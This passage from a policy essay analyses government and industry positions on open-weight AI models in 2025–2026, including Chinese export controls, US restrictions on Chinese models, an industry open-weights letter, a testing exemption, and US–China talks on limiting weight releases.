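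Companies' treatment of cyber abilities followed official policy more closely. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect this to the reduced offensive abilities of new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. Tencent released its weakened model, Hy4, in early November, only weeks after the draft, so it may have started weakening the model earlier, for its own reasons or because of earlier official warnings. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon have cyber abilities that could do real harm, and later biological ones.

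### The American plan, and two smaller countries

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, makes a similar strategic argument for open models. It says they could become global standards in some areas of business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value", and that the leading ones should reflect American values. It recommends making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power, and helping small businesses adopt open models. It leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its models.

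American companies followed this plan even less closely than Chinese companies followed theirs. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the plan appeared, but Altman had already announced the model in March. Meta stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model in April of the next year.

Some researchers want the government to do more. The ATOM Project, a campaign for "American Truly Open Models", counts at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models match or beat the best American one. It argues that the United States needs better open models to support research, win a larger share of the market and secure its own technology. Jeremy Howard, who had argued for openness as a check on concentrated power, is one of its signatories. He presumably still believes that, but a national campaign can also draw support from people whose main concern is that their country wins.

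France mainly wants a domestic supplier of AI models. In late 2023 its government, along with Germany's and Italy's, resisted binding European rules for general-purpose models that would have affected the French developer Mistral. A few months later, Mistral did not release the weights of its strongest model. France lost little of what it wanted, because Mistral could still install models on French machines.

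In the United Arab Emirates, the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi began publishing its Falcon models in 2023. The models gave a small country an international reputation in AI. But the country depends on American chips, which gives the US government influence over its choices. Its leading AI company, G42, said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the next year.

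### The argument over banning Chinese models

In the summer of 2025, before Kimi K3, the US Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain security powers to restrict Chinese open models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which draws on reporting by Axios, the administration dropped the idea because some officials feared regulation would slow innovation. Several of those officials later left, and officials concerned with national security gained influence.

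Kimi K3 launched on 16 July 2026 and within a day had overtaken Anthropic's best model on a popular coding leaderboard. A few days later, Axios reported that officials were again considering limits. One option was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Officials had also discussed public warnings about security and an order that would make American companies legally responsible for the security of Chinese models they hosted.

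An unnamed source close to the government told Axios that the real policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists the policy's parts as procurement rules, threats of sanctions, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that enough legal uncertainty would make banks and other regulated businesses avoid Chinese models without a formal ban.

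On 22 July, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the administration supported open source AI, "but open source is not open season on American IP". He threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that secretly trained their models on large amounts of output from American models (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

### The industry letter

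In a letter published on 24 July, NVIDIA and 24 other companies asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter did not mention China. The companies also wanted more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They defended training one model on another's outputs as a normal technique, but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern, which was compatible with Bessent's position.

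Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face were among the first signatories, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. This was only roughly true, because Meta had been letting selected customers try an API for its closed Muse Spark since April.

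The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A day later it had more than 270. Google, Amazon and SpaceX are also on the list, but Anthropic is not, and its chief executive answered the letter's safety claims in a separate statement.

Closed laboratories gave up little by signing the letter, which didn't require them to publish anything. Both OpenAI and Google already had open models weaker than their best closed ones. The laboratories' signatures are therefore poor evidence that they would accept any loss to keep open models legal.

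Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) noted the awkward coincidence that Xi was making much the same argument for openness that month. The US and Chinese governments can both support open models while each wants its own country's models to win.

### The testing exemption and the bill

On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new safety tests would leave out open-weight models. The tests are part of a voluntary programme, ordered by Trump in June, that would let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the programme covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities.

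The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasises that the exemption spares Chinese developers, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, emphasises that it spares American ones. Both reports are consistent with a programme that covers only closed American models. The exact terms are hard to check because the White House did not plan to publish its rules.

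The exemption is understandable for Chinese companies, which had little reason to volunteer for an American test. It is harder to defend for American companies, because one that expected a bad result could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which would also remove its control over the model. Officials may have recognized this problem, since Xinhua adds that open models could still face review after a jump in ability.

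A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 27 August would do more to support American developers. H.R. 10152, which appears to be the proposed Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would direct the commerce secretary to support the adoption and use of American open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as a Republican bill before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its supporters could introduce it again.

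The administration has restricted one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, through procurement. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The administration has not announced a general ban, and private companies can still use Chinese models. This looks much like the slower policy that Axios's source described in July.

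### How a government changes the bargain

The first developer in the earlier bargaining model would stop publishing for anything above $50 million a year. Suppose its government values the foreign influence it gains from the developer's model at $300 million. A rival's offer of $60 million would suit the company, but the government would lose far more than the company gained. The government could block the deal by refusing a licence, withdrawing contracts or telling the founder to say no. To satisfy both the company and the government, the rival would have to offer things worth more than $350 million, and most of that would have to go to the government.

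China has intervened in a private deal in a similar way. In 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold its American assets, Beijing added algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale. It would have the same power over a deal in which a Chinese laboratory agreed to withhold its models in return for an American company's money.

A government can also solve the holdout problem among its own developers. In the earlier example with three developers, paying all of them enough not to cheat cost $870 million a year. A law that made all three stop publishing, with a fine larger than the $290 million each could gain by publishing alone, would achieve the same result without payments or antitrust risk.

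A government could also use the same power to destroy an agreement. If the government in the first example paid its developers $100 million a year to publish, the price of stopping would immediately rise from $50 million to $150 million. Developers that had signed a private agreement would all want to leave it at the same time.

Holdouts would also weaken an agreement between governments. If only the United States and China restricted the release of weights, foreign users would turn to the best open models from France or the United Arab Emirates. But few countries have developers close to the frontier, so such an agreement would need fewer members than one between companies.

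### What Beijing might want in return

An equal limit on open weights would hurt China more than the United States. In Raschka's December figures, the best open model was Chinese, and the best American one was 84 days further behind. American companies also lead in closed models, so they would gain many of the customers that Chinese developers lost. Beijing would probably ask for something extra in return for agreeing to the limit.

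| What Washington could offer | Why Beijing might want it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese companies could train better models and serve foreign customers themselves | The same chips would reduce the American lead |
| Market access, or a promise not to impose new sanctions | Chinese companies could earn more abroad from hosted services | American officials distrust those services |
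| The same limit on American open weights | Foreign users couldn't switch to new American open models | The United States would give up less than China |
| A limit on closed American models too | The American lead would grow more slowly | Trump opposes international limits on AI, and inspectors would have to work inside laboratories |

Chips would give China a reason to accept an agreement and also make it easier to keep, since a company with enough of them relies less on foreign users to run its models. The United States could license the chips in stages, for example by approving a shipment every three months as long as no Chinese developer published a model above an agreed capability threshold. If one did, the United States could stop later shipments but couldn't recover the chips it had already delivered. The developer might also have used those chips to train the model, which would make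 the breach more dangerous.

China's draft export controls could help Beijing keep its side of an agreement. Officials who already register and license transfers of the largest models could refuse licenses for models above the threshold. But this would work only if the rules also covered publication inside China. Otherwise a developer could post its weights on a Chinese website, and foreigners could download them or get copies from someone who had.

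### What the two governments have discussed

The first talks, in May 2026, concerned access to powerful models. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in Beijing that the two countries would agree on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Publishing a model's weights makes them available to all such actors, so this aim conflicts with publishing the most dangerous models. Bessent thought the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. He also wanted to build American values into the practices and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Beijing would be hard to persuade, because it wants influence over standards itself.

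In September, before meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent said he expected the discussions "to cover both open and closed weight models", according to Reuters' *Bessent says US open to discussing shared AI risks with China* (2026). At the meeting on 20 September, he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, which removed the most obvious thing to trade for restraint on weights.

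Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the reported outcomes sets a rule for open weights.

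Wider relations between the United States and China make a trade difficult for now. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

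A plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release may be the most promising part of the talks for an agreement on weights. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* lists it among the aims Bessent set out in November. If the two governments used the same test for biological weapons risk, for example, they could agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, even if they disagreed about what its developer should have to do. But the American programme currently exempts open models, so Washington would first have to decide whether to test American open models.
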